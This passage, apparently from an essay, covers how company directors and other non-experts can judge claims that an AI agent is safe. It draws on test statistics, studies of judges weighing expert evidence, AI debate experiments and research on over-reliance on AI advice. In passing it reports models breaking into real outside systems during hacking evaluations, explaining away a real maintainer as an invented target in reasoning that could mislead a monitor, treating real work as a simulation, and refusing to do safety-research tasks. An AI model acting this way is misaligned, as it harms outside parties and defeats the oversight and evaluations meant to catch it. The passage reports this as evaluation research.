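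A decision maker judging the invented claim needs to know whether the agent had a chance to misbehave in all 300 tests. If it crashed or refused to start in 100 of them, it had only 200 chances, and the bound rises to 1.5%. In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case of four models sabotaging AI safety research, but two of the models often refused to engage with the work. A model that refuses to do the work cannot sabotage it, and some customers would regard the refusal itself as misbehaviour.

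### The result that would have stopped the release

The last idea is to ask what test result would have stopped the release. If nobody can name one, the tests had no bearing on the decision. Even if a single failure would have stopped it, the tests could still miss rare misbehavior. A model that misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74), and at a million tasks a day it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

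The engineers may also have repaired each failure they found and run the tests again. If the repairs fix only those cases and the overall failure rate stays at 1%, each new round of 300 tests has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one such result is about 63%. So a director should ask how many rounds came before this one. She should also ask in advance which excuses for bad behaviour the company will accept. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. They note that OpenAI found models reasoning this way in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though the work was real.

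Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, offer policymakers a more orderly way to ask many of these questions. Their guide, published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has three steps:

1. **Decide what the claim is about.** It may be a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or a construct, which they can't, such as intelligence. The directors' summary changes from one to the other halfway through, since "never misbehaved in 300 tests" is a count and "safe" is a construct.
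2. **State the claim.** "Safe to deploy" might become "this version, with these tools and a person approving every payment, will cause serious damage in fewer than one task in 100,000". Written like that, the claim is plainly far ahead of the evidence, because a bound of 1% is 1,000 times too high.
3. **Review the evidence.** The guide has five questions for this step, each for a different kind of validity.

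| Kind of validity | Question in the guide | What the directors might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all relevant cases? | Which kinds of damage did nobody test for? |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with a known, validated standard? | Did earlier models that did badly on these tests cause more trouble in use? |
| Construct | Does it measure the intended thing? | Did the agent behave well, or did it recognise the test? |
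| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | Did the tests last as long as customers' tasks? |
| Consequential | What are the effects of using the result? | Will customers stop checking the agent's work once they hear it is safe? |

Salaudeen and colleagues try the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer specialised questions across the sciences needs more evidence, and the claim that it can reason in general is largely unsupported. The same method applies to the 300 tests, which support the claim that the testers recorded no misbehaviour, and perhaps the claim that misbehaviour is rarer than 1% in similar tasks, but not the claim that the agent is safe.

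The guide focuses on claims about what models can do, although Salaudeen and colleagues say that the method also suits claims about risk. Risk claims are harder to support, and Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot support some of them at all. The five questions leave out the number of tests, so a company could answer all of them well about an evaluation with only 30 tasks, and a director would still need the 3/n rule. The guide also offers no evidence that policymakers who use it judge claims better.

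### What the list misses

The director can work out the upper bound and the effect of repeated attempts from the summary alone, and sometimes she can catch a misleading percentage. For everything else, the ideas only help her decide what to ask. She then depends on the company for the answer and has to judge whether to believe it.

Her questions would not reveal some weaknesses, because the company itself doesn't know about them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because somebody had configured the exercises wrongly. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records of test runs. That scan missed a set of records containing the fourth case, from January 2026, so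 an honest Anthropic executive could have given a board the wrong number of incidents that summer. The company has since searched about 481 million records, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Missed failures change the arithmetic too. If the company's checks catch only half of all misbehaviour, 300 apparently clean tests give an upper bound of 2% on the misbehaviour rate instead of 1%. To find out what share the checks catch, somebody has to read a sample of the records closely, or plant some failures and count how many the checks find. Either method takes access and skill.

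Reading the records can also take specialist knowledge. When AISI asked Mythos 5 whether the software maintainer was real, the model often pointed to a file called CLAUDE.md in his project and concluded that he was an invented character, planted as a target. Programmers know that many human developers have such files, which usually just contain instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a director might find the argument plausible. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, and all those they observed favoured continuing the attack. Such arguments can also mislead monitoring software. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, its monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

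The opposite danger is that almost every claim will fail some item on the list. No company can run three million realistic tests on every version of its agent, so a director who demands them will reject every release or, more likely, learn to ignore the rule. She can use the rule better by asking the company to release the agent to a small group of customers first. If they give it 1,000 tasks a day, a 1% failure rate would produce about ten failures a day, which somebody should soon notice. After 30 days and 30,000 real tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 0.01%. This works only if someone reliably detects failures and the early customers resemble the later ones. It doesn't help with dangers so severe that even one failure is unacceptable.

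### How to find out whether the list works for directors

A useful study would measure how much the list of eight ideas covers. Specialists who haven't seen the list could review 100 past safety claims, with full access to the records, and record every serious weakness they find. Other people would then estimate what share of those weaknesses a reader of the summary could have suspected by using the list. If the share were 70%, the list would be worth teaching to every board. At 20%, directors would still need specialists for most of the work.

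A second study would test the directors themselves. Researchers could randomly assign them to an hour on the eight ideas or an hour-long general briefing on AI, then give everyone the same ten summaries and a deadline. Five of the claims would be sound and five flawed, and some of the flaws should be ones that the eight ideas don't cover. The researchers would have to score the sound claims too, because a director who rejected everything would be right about all five flawed ones. They should also record what further evidence each director asks for, since most of the ideas help a director question a claim rather than settle whether it is sound.

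Such a trial would need about 170 directors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% in the share who catch a single flawed claim. Having each director judge ten claims would reduce that number, but by less than a factor of ten, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Recruiting so many directors would be hard, but students would be a poor substitute because they have never had to stop a product that their colleagues wanted to sell.

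The most informative result would be for flaws that the eight ideas don't cover. If directors who had learned the ideas caught the flaws they had learned about but missed more of the others than the comparison group did, the hour spent learning the ideas would have made them overconfident. Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts gives reason to fear this.

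## Whether untrained judges can tell sound evidence from flawed

Researchers have studied American judges more closely than any other non-experts who rule on technical claims. A judge who has never worked in a laboratory may have an afternoon to decide whether a jury should hear expert testimony on toxicology or firearms. The four directors are in a similar position when an engineer tells them that the model "never misbehaved".

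Since 1993 federal judges have followed the standard that the Supreme Court set in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, and many states have adopted it too. The trial judge must check that an expert's method is reliable before the jury hears about it. The Court suggested several factors: whether people can test the method and have done so, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed and published it, and whether specialists generally accept it. Testability and error rates concern the evidence itself, while peer review and acceptance are second-order evidence. Judges are therefore expected both to follow the argument and to judge the experts.

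### How well judges understood the standard

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative random sample of 400 state court judges by telephone. About 71% of the judges they approached took part. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, whatever standard their state used for admitting expert evidence. But only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% of error rate.

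A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong, so a judge who understood this would want to know what test result would have stopped a model's release. An error rate is how often a method gives the wrong answer. A safety test can pass a dangerous model or fail a safe one, and a director needs to know how often it makes each error.

The survey may understate what the judges could do in court, because explaining an idea over the telephone is harder than recognising it in a case. It is also 25 years old, and some judges have taken science courses since then. Still, only 16 of the 400 judges (4%) were marked as understanding the idea, and the marking would have to be very harsh to produce so low a figure if judges were generally well informed.

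*Up to the Courts* (Skene, 2018) retells a story from Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York. In 2008 a firearms examiner wanted to testify that shell casings from a crime scene matched a defendant's gun. Rakoff asked for the error rate, and the examiner said it was zero. When Rakoff asked how that was possible, the examiner said that every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction. People without a science degree can see the problem with this answer, which is that the examiner's own testimony may have helped produce those convictions.

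The judges in the survey disagreed about which factors mattered most, but gave somewhat more weight to general acceptance. Relying on general acceptance is sensible for people who doubt their own grasp of the science. It would help a board less, because AI experts have no settled view on severe risks.

### Sound and flawed versions of the same research

Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested what judges would do with evidence, which a survey of their knowledge can't show. They gave judges a description of an expert's psychological research and varied whether the research had passed peer review and whether its design was sound. The flawed versions contained a confound, lacked a control group, or left room for the experimenter's expectations to affect the result. The table gives invented examples of how each flaw might appear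 in a safety claim.

| Version | What it means | Example in a safety claim | Effect of scientific training on judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | The design supports the conclusion | Both models did the same tasks with the same tools | Trained judges rated it higher |
| Confound | Something else differs between the groups | The new model looks safer than the old one, but had easier tasks | Trained judges rated it lower |
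| No control group | Nothing to compare the result with | The company credits its new filter for the lack of attacks, but never checked how many to expect without it | None |
| Possible experimenter bias | The researcher's hopes could affect the result | The engineer who marks the borderline runs knows which model she wants to pass | None |

Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence. Neither the soundness of the research nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal affected their answers.

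About 83% of the judges would have kept the research out, so they were not gullible, but they would have rejected the sound study about as often as the flawed ones. A board that voted this way would block many dangerous releases, but it would block safe ones about as often, and anyone who checked only the dangerous releases would think it was doing an excellent job.

Judges with scientific training were better than untrained judges at spotting the confound, but no better at spotting the missing control group or the possible bias. Kovera and McAuliff did not assign judges to training at random, so the trained judges may already have been more interested in science. Their results somewhat support the idea that directors can learn to notice particular flaws, but offer little evidence that learning about one flaw helps them notice others.

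The results also raise doubts about having non-experts judge the experts instead of the evidence. Peer review is one of the simplest pieces of second-order evidence, and the judges ignored it. Perhaps they knew that journals publish plenty of weak studies. But if judges don't use a cue that the Supreme Court has recommended to them, directors seem unlikely to use subtler ones, such as whether two experts relied on the same 200 tasks.

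### Relying on lawyers and jurors to catch the rest

The judges' decisions in the experiment correlated with how well they thought jurors could evaluate science and how well they thought cross-examination and opposing experts would expose its flaws. So a judge may let doubtful evidence through partly because they expect someone else to check it later. A board could easily rely on its auditor in the same way, while the auditor assumes that the board will ask the hard questions.

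In Daubert the Supreme Court accepted that some evidence would be "shaky but admissible", and relied on vigorous cross-examination and contrary evidence to challenge it. It also warned that expert evidence can be powerful and misleading because it is hard to evaluate. Skene doubts that these checks work well for forensic methods that depend on an examiner's judgement. Jurors rarely have the experience to recognise a method's limits, and a lawyer can't cross-examine a process that happens in the examiner's head. If nobody tells jurors how often the method fails, they tend to give the expert's conclusion too much weight. This is a legal argument, not an experiment with jurors, but it leads to the useful recommendation that laypeople be given clearly stated error rates from good studies, which they can weigh.

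Courts have also been very reluctant to exclude methods that police and prosecutors have long relied on, even when the science behind them is weak. Directors may feel the same reluctance to stop a product their colleagues have worked on for a year. Some judges compromise by letting a firearms examiner describe the similarities between two casings but not say how likely it is that different guns produced them. A board could similarly accept "no misbehaviour in 300 tests" and strike "safe to deploy" from the minutes. Critics say this compromise is ineffective in court and can mislead jurors, and it would achieve little in a boardroom if the board then approved the release anyway.

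People can also notice a flaw in evidence and still act on it. Michal, Zhong and Shah (2021), in *When and why do people act on flawed science*, gave 87 American students two invented news articles about ways to improve learning. One described a study of exercise in which participants chose whether to exercise and reported their own progress. The other described a study of tidy classrooms in which half the participants came from a maths class and half from an English class, and all took a maths exam.

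The students rated the evidence for exercise at 3.29 out of 5 and the evidence for tidiness at 2.60. About half pointed out the problem with the two classes when they explained their ratings. But when asked what they would do as teachers, they were more willing to tidy the classroom (3.87) than to add exercise (3.25), because tidying seemed more plausible to them. A second experiment, which added virtual reality and napping at school, produced the same pattern.

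Tidying a classroom takes almost no effort, so doing it on weak evidence is not foolish, but releasing a dangerous model could do great harm. Still, the finding suggests that a director who already expects the model to be harmless could see that 300 tests are too few and vote to release it anyway. Teaching her to find flaws would not change that vote. It might help if, before seeing the results, she wrote down how much evidence would be enough.

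### When a summary is too easy to read

A well-written summary may make matters worse by increasing readers' confidence. In *When science becomes too easy* (2016), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had laypeople read either popular science articles or articles with more scientific detail. Readers of the popular versions were more confident in their own judgement and more willing to override experts, which psychologists call the easiness effect. Warning readers that the subject was complex and controversial reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

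One likely reason is that popular articles condense the science and present it as certain, while research papers mostly describe it in terms of probabilities. The executive's staff likewise cut the hacking evaluation down to a short, clear and certain summary for the committee. A director who reads it misses the omitted information and may also feel less need to ask for it.

The experiments tested laypeople reading popular science. Directors may be warier, since they know that the people who write their summaries often want something from them. Confidence in a simplified account is also harmless when the account is right. Elgin's example of the ideal gas shows that a simplification can help people understand, as long as they know where it no longer holds.

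The remedy is probably to add specific doubts to the summary, because the director can act on them. A general warning that AI testing is complicated would also help, but probably less. Three sentences would be enough here: the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 54%, one week of extra work raised the score by nine points, and the engineer suspects that one good tool would take the model past the threshold. The summary would be much less comfortable to read, but it would still fit on two pages.

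### Listening to two AI systems argue

If directors can't find the flaws themselves, somebody else could point them out. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person who can't check the answer decides which is right. Researchers hope that people can recognise a good refutation they would never have thought of. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the adviser.

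*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites two 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, which found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Debate had better results in experiments from 2023 and 2024. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in these experiments were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. When that adviser was human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured important evidence.

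Two more recent experiments measured people's beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of debate from what they already knew. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate also helped people correct their answers, and those who had been less confident gained more. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

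These are real improvements, but people in the COVID-19 experiment were still wrong about 30% of the time after a debate, an error rate few boards would accept when deciding whether to release a model.

The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look more helpful than it is, because real advisers are not wrong half the time. If an adviser is right on 90% of questions, a director who always agrees with him will be right 90% of the time, and a debate that leaves her right 70% of the time would make her worse off. The same debate would help her greatly if he were right on only half the questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra aids gave people no overall advantage over simply questioning a capable AI model that was free to give its own answer. In July 2025 the researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which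 any such method had beaten simple questioning. The 2026 experiment doesn't fill that gap, because its single adviser had to argue for one candidate answer.

The right comparison for the committee depends on whether its engineer would warn them about a dangerous model. If she would, the directors may do best to question her closely. If the company expects her to defend the release whatever the tests show, she is much more like the adviser with an assigned answer, and the directors need to hear from someone who argues against her.

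The opponent would need to see the same records as the engineer. A critic who has read only the two-page summary can't reveal the engineer's hunch about the missing tool. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier experiments often depended on recovering source material hidden from the judge. Those judges lacked access to the material more than the knowledge to understand it, so debaters could help by bringing out the right facts. A director who has the engineer's full report but can't interpret it has a different problem, and success with hidden texts is weaker evidence that debate would solve it.

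Debate may also become less useful as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but success declined in all four games as the gap widened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier AI company using such methods in production. A board could try debate now, without any AI, by paying a specialist to argue against the release in front of the engineer who supports it.

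### Asking an AI model for the verdict

A director short of time might ask an AI model which safety claims to believe instead of evaluating the argument. AI judges have sometimes done better than people. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI models imitating people of various backgrounds reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. That advantage may not carry over to new safety arguments, because a model has read thousands of documents containing facts about COVID-19 but none that establish whether a new argument is sound.

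*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is closer to the director's question. It tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research as experienced researchers do. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident that one was clearly better. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

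Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that neatly answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that. This second tendency should especially concern a director, because a developer can easily write a safety case that answers every question neatly.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on this test, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

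The comparison between models and humans in *TASTE* is not entirely fair. In the online discussion, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other before settling their answers and the models had not. One of *TASTE*'s creators conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

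The results for human experts may matter more to a board. Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Discussion did not raise that figure overall. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when a researcher still felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals, as happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons. When researchers felt strongly confident before discussion, agreement was 59%.

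Choosing between research proposals is harder than spotting a missing control group, and some of these researchers had only six months' experience in AI safety. Even so, a director who asks one specialist for a quick opinion on a matter of judgement may learn very little. She would do better to have two specialists debate the question, then ask each how sure they are.

### Testing boards directly

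A judge hears from both sides, while a board may hear only from people who want the release. But a board can order more tests or postpone the decision for a month, and some directors of AI companies know far more science than the average judge did in 2001. Because of these differences, the percentages from the courts are weak evidence about boards. The possibility that experienced people reject sound and flawed evidence at the same rate deserves more attention than those percentages, because a board could not detect it from its own record.

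Researchers could test whether directors can tell sound safety evidence from flawed by adapting Kovera and McAuliff's design. They would write a sound and a flawed version of several safety claims and give each director one version of each claim. Some directors would get a polished two-page summary, and others a summary of the same length that states the error rate and the best objection. The researchers would also vary the help available: none, an adviser who must defend the release, an adviser free to say what he thinks, or two specialists with the full records who argue opposite sides.

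Each group's score would be the share of sound claims it approved minus the share of flawed claims it approved. The judges would have scored about zero, because they turned away most of the flawed research but about the same share of the sound research. If directors scored well with a better summary and no help, that would suggest they can follow the argument themselves. If they scored well only after hearing two specialists debate, boards should spend their money on specialists to argue opposing sides rather than on courses for directors. If a frank adviser worked just as well as a debate, the board's main task would be to make sure its engineers can safely be frank.

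## Whether explanations and AI knowledge make trust match reliability

A frank adviser is useful to a board only if the directors believe her when she is right and doubt her when she is wrong. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use machines, Lee and See use the term "calibration" for this match between trust and actual ability. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could come to harm. The agent can be a machine or another person.

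People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automatic navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first mistake overtrust and the second distrust. They add that good trust is specific, so a director might trust an engineer's hacking tests without trusting her view of biological weapons.

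### Counting both kinds of mistake

Trust is an attitude and hard to observe, so researchers mostly measure reliance, which is what people do with advice. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. In an invented example, an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. User A accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Her over-reliance rate is 70%, even though accepting 90% of a good adviser's answers sounds sensible.

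| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 16 | 8 |
| Share of all advice accepted | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| User's own final answers that are right | 82 | 68 | 84 |

User B accepts 80% of the answers from an adviser who is right 80% of the time. His trust matches the adviser's reliability on average, but he chooses which answers to accept no better than chance, and he would do better by accepting them all. User C also accepts 80% but does much better, because she can partly tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If every answer were a claim that some model is safe to release, User A would have approved 14 dangerous models and User C eight.

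Some common measures do not capture this difference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one called weight of advice, which is the share of the distance people move from their first estimate towards the advice they receive. If a director puts the chance of danger at 10%, hears 2% from the engineer and settles on 4%, she has moved six of the eight points, a weight of 0.75. The weight is the same whether the engineer was right or wrong.

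Accuracy can also mislead, because when an adviser is mostly right, anything that makes people accept more advice will tend to raise their score. If User A became five percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, she would accept four more right answers and one more wrong one. Her score would rise from 82 to 85, but she would be no better at spotting mistakes. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists who trusted an AI system more made better use of its correct advice but resisted its incorrect advice less.

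### Showing people how the answer came about

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI system is wrong, as many researchers had hoped. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment sale prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. People who saw a short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but no better at following its predictions when doing so would have improved their estimates.

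The last two apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who had seen the formula corrected these errors less than people who hadn't. The formula seems to have distracted them from the bathrooms, because the gap almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual.

This result is a problem for the view that decision makers should follow a safety argument themselves. People learned to predict a model without learning to catch its mistakes, and predicting how a safety argument would behave is one of the five capabilities in Barrett and colleagues' method. The method tests separately for planted errors, which this result suggests is one of its better features.

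*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explained why earlier studies had found explanations more helpful. Most had used AI systems far more accurate than the people they advised, so an explanation could help just by persuading people to accept the AI's answer. In one earlier study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. Bansal and colleagues instead had 1,626 people judge reviews and solve logic problems with an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations added nothing beyond showing how confident the AI was. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

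Language models now write much more fluent explanations, which might have changed the result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Some saw only a prediction from GPT-4o, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations made people measurably more accurate. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and their reliance on wrong predictions seems to have grown at least as much as their reliance on right ones. GPT-4o is an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect a very different result.

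*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing people the answer first and the explanation second. After people saw the answer, their accuracy rose, but only to 49.8%, even though they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After they saw the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve.

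In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right. User A's hypothetical improvement from 82 to 85 had the same pattern.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles and gives the best overall estimate of this effect. Compared with no help, AI advice with explanations improved performance by about half a standard deviation, enough to move an average performer to roughly the 70th percentile. Compared with AI advice alone, explanations added 0.09 standard deviations, which would move the same person to about the 54th percentile. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and could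 easily have been zero. Haag measured accuracy, not calibration, so even this small gain may partly come from people accepting more advice.

Explanations sometimes help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training judged radiology reports more accurately when they saw an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do, and it lists good explanations among the reasons. In three of those 11, however, people sometimes relied on the AI too much, especially when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short. Directors face both conditions when they have little time to read a polished summary.

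These experiments mostly tested quick judgements, and participants could not question whoever wrote the explanation. A director can ask the engineer what would change her mind, and may learn more from the answer than from the summary. The results are a reason to be suspicious of explanations supplied with a conclusion, but they are much weaker evidence about explanations that a director gets by asking hard questions.

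### Confidence scores and prompts to think

A statement of confidence is much shorter than an explanation and may be more useful. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 work, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a model was than when they saw only its prediction. In Cau and Spano's study of people deciding on loans and job candidates, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor in both tasks.

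A second invented example shows why stating confidence can help. The adviser who is right 80% of the time marks half of her answers "sure" and half "unsure". She is right on 95% of the "sure" answers and 65% of the "unsure" ones. Of her 20 errors per 100 answers, between 17 and 18 are then in the unsure half, so a busy director can check those answers first. If she marks everything "sure", the label doesn't help the director choose which answers to check. A board that asks its engineer for a probability therefore also has to find out, over many claims, whether she is right about as often as she says. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes that stating uncertainty can reduce reliance, but this is an improvement only if people mainly reduce their reliance on wrong answers.

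Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did. People tended to like the more demanding designs less, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy effortful thinking. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of 108 people making decisions about diabetes, explains that these designs are used because people often judge quickly and may ignore an explanation altogether.

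According to Marusich and colleagues, a permanent warning tended to improve how people relied on a language model in a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues. Other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed people down.

The easiest version for a board is to have each director write down her own estimate before she opens the summary. The apartment experiments give this some support, because people who made an estimate before they saw the model were better at correcting its errors. This would take a director five minutes, but she needs to know something about the subject for her estimate to be useful.

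Advice can discourage people from saying that nobody knows the answer, even when that is true. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice from an AI had this effect even when people had a financial reason to be accurate. The study deliberately used questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the effect may be different with an AI that is usually right. If the effect also occurs with advice from people, a confident engineer could make directors less willing to record that their understanding is "insufficient", even if nothing she says is false.

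### People who already know more about AI

If explanations do so little, people's own knowledge of AI may matter more. Several studies have measured what people already know about AI and compared it with how they treat AI systems.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, most of which used a written test of AI knowledge. People who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Among 234 students, those who got ten more of the 25 questions right were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to let an AI do their written assignments. Tully and colleagues think the main reason is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works.

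The pattern depended on the task in the last study, which had 1,006 participants. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as humour or feeling, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks that need only logic or calculation. Most people expect those who know more about AI to be keener on it for every kind of task. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 senior executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

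The studies don't show that knowledge makes people properly cautious about AI. A person can be unwilling to use AI for bad reasons, so willingness to use it is not the same as trust that matches its reliability. In one of the studies, people who knew more about AI were less interested in AI products even though they thought AI was more capable.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024) tested whether people could judge their own performance when using AI. In the study, 246 people attempted 20 logic problems with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly did not get more problems right, but they overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

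This is only a weak reason for modesty about AI expertise. People rated their own knowledge, so the correlation may just mean that confident people rate themselves highly on everything. It is also unclear whether AI caused the overestimates. In a second experiment, which offered a bonus for accurate estimates, people using AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 points and people working without it by 3.9.

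Other studies rely even more on what people say about themselves. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that the link between finding a system explainable and feeling that they understood it was stronger among those with more AI literacy. This could reflect real understanding or just a more convincing feeling of it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) assumes that literacy changes how students rely on AI, not how much. That is plausible and would explain why simple measures of use give such mixed results.

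The study most needed here would properly test people's AI knowledge and measure their over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Tully and colleagues tested AI knowledge but did not measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* compared people's judgements with the truth, but used their own ratings of their AI knowledge instead of a test.

### Why a director cannot learn from experience

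All these experiments measure trust in an AI system's answers. A director must decide how much to trust a person's claim about an AI system, and usually never learns whether the claim was true. Lee and See's definition covers both cases, but the error rates from the experiments may not apply to the director's case, if only because an engineer has a career to protect and can tell the director things she left out of her report.

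The lack of feedback is a bigger difference. Lee and See describe people as basing their trust in an agent on its performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what it is for, including any motive to lie). The committee can ask how the engineer ran her tests and whether she gains from the release. But it knows very little about her performance, because nobody has gone back to check her earlier claims.

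A director can learn much more about an engineer's reliability when someone checks the engineer's claims. Suppose one engineer's claims are right 95% of the time and another's 70%, and the director thinks she is equally likely to be dealing with either. If someone checks 20 claims and finds one wrong, she can be about 98% sure that this is the better engineer. If nobody checks, and each wrong claim has only a 5% chance of coming to light through a visible failure, the better engineer has a 95% chance of a spotless record after 20 claims and the worse one has a 74% chance. A spotless record should then raise her confidence that this is the better engineer from 50% to only about 56%.

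The feedback a board does get is also one-sided, because an attack may show that the board was wrong to approve a release, but nothing shows that it was wrong to reject one. A board could have a record like User B's and believe it was like User C's.

Feedback alone may not be enough to make trust match reliability. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve their accuracy. In the apartment experiments, people saw the true prices of ten apartments during practice and still missed errors on the two unusual apartments. A board that has learned how reliable its engineer is about ordinary chatbots might be similarly unprepared to judge her first claim about an agent that works unsupervised for a week. But without feedback, the director can't correct herself, however well she understands AI.

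### What a record of past claims would contain

A company could supply much of the missing feedback by keeping a list of its safety claims and going back to check them. These entries are invented:

| Claim | Stated confidence | Board's decision | Later check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
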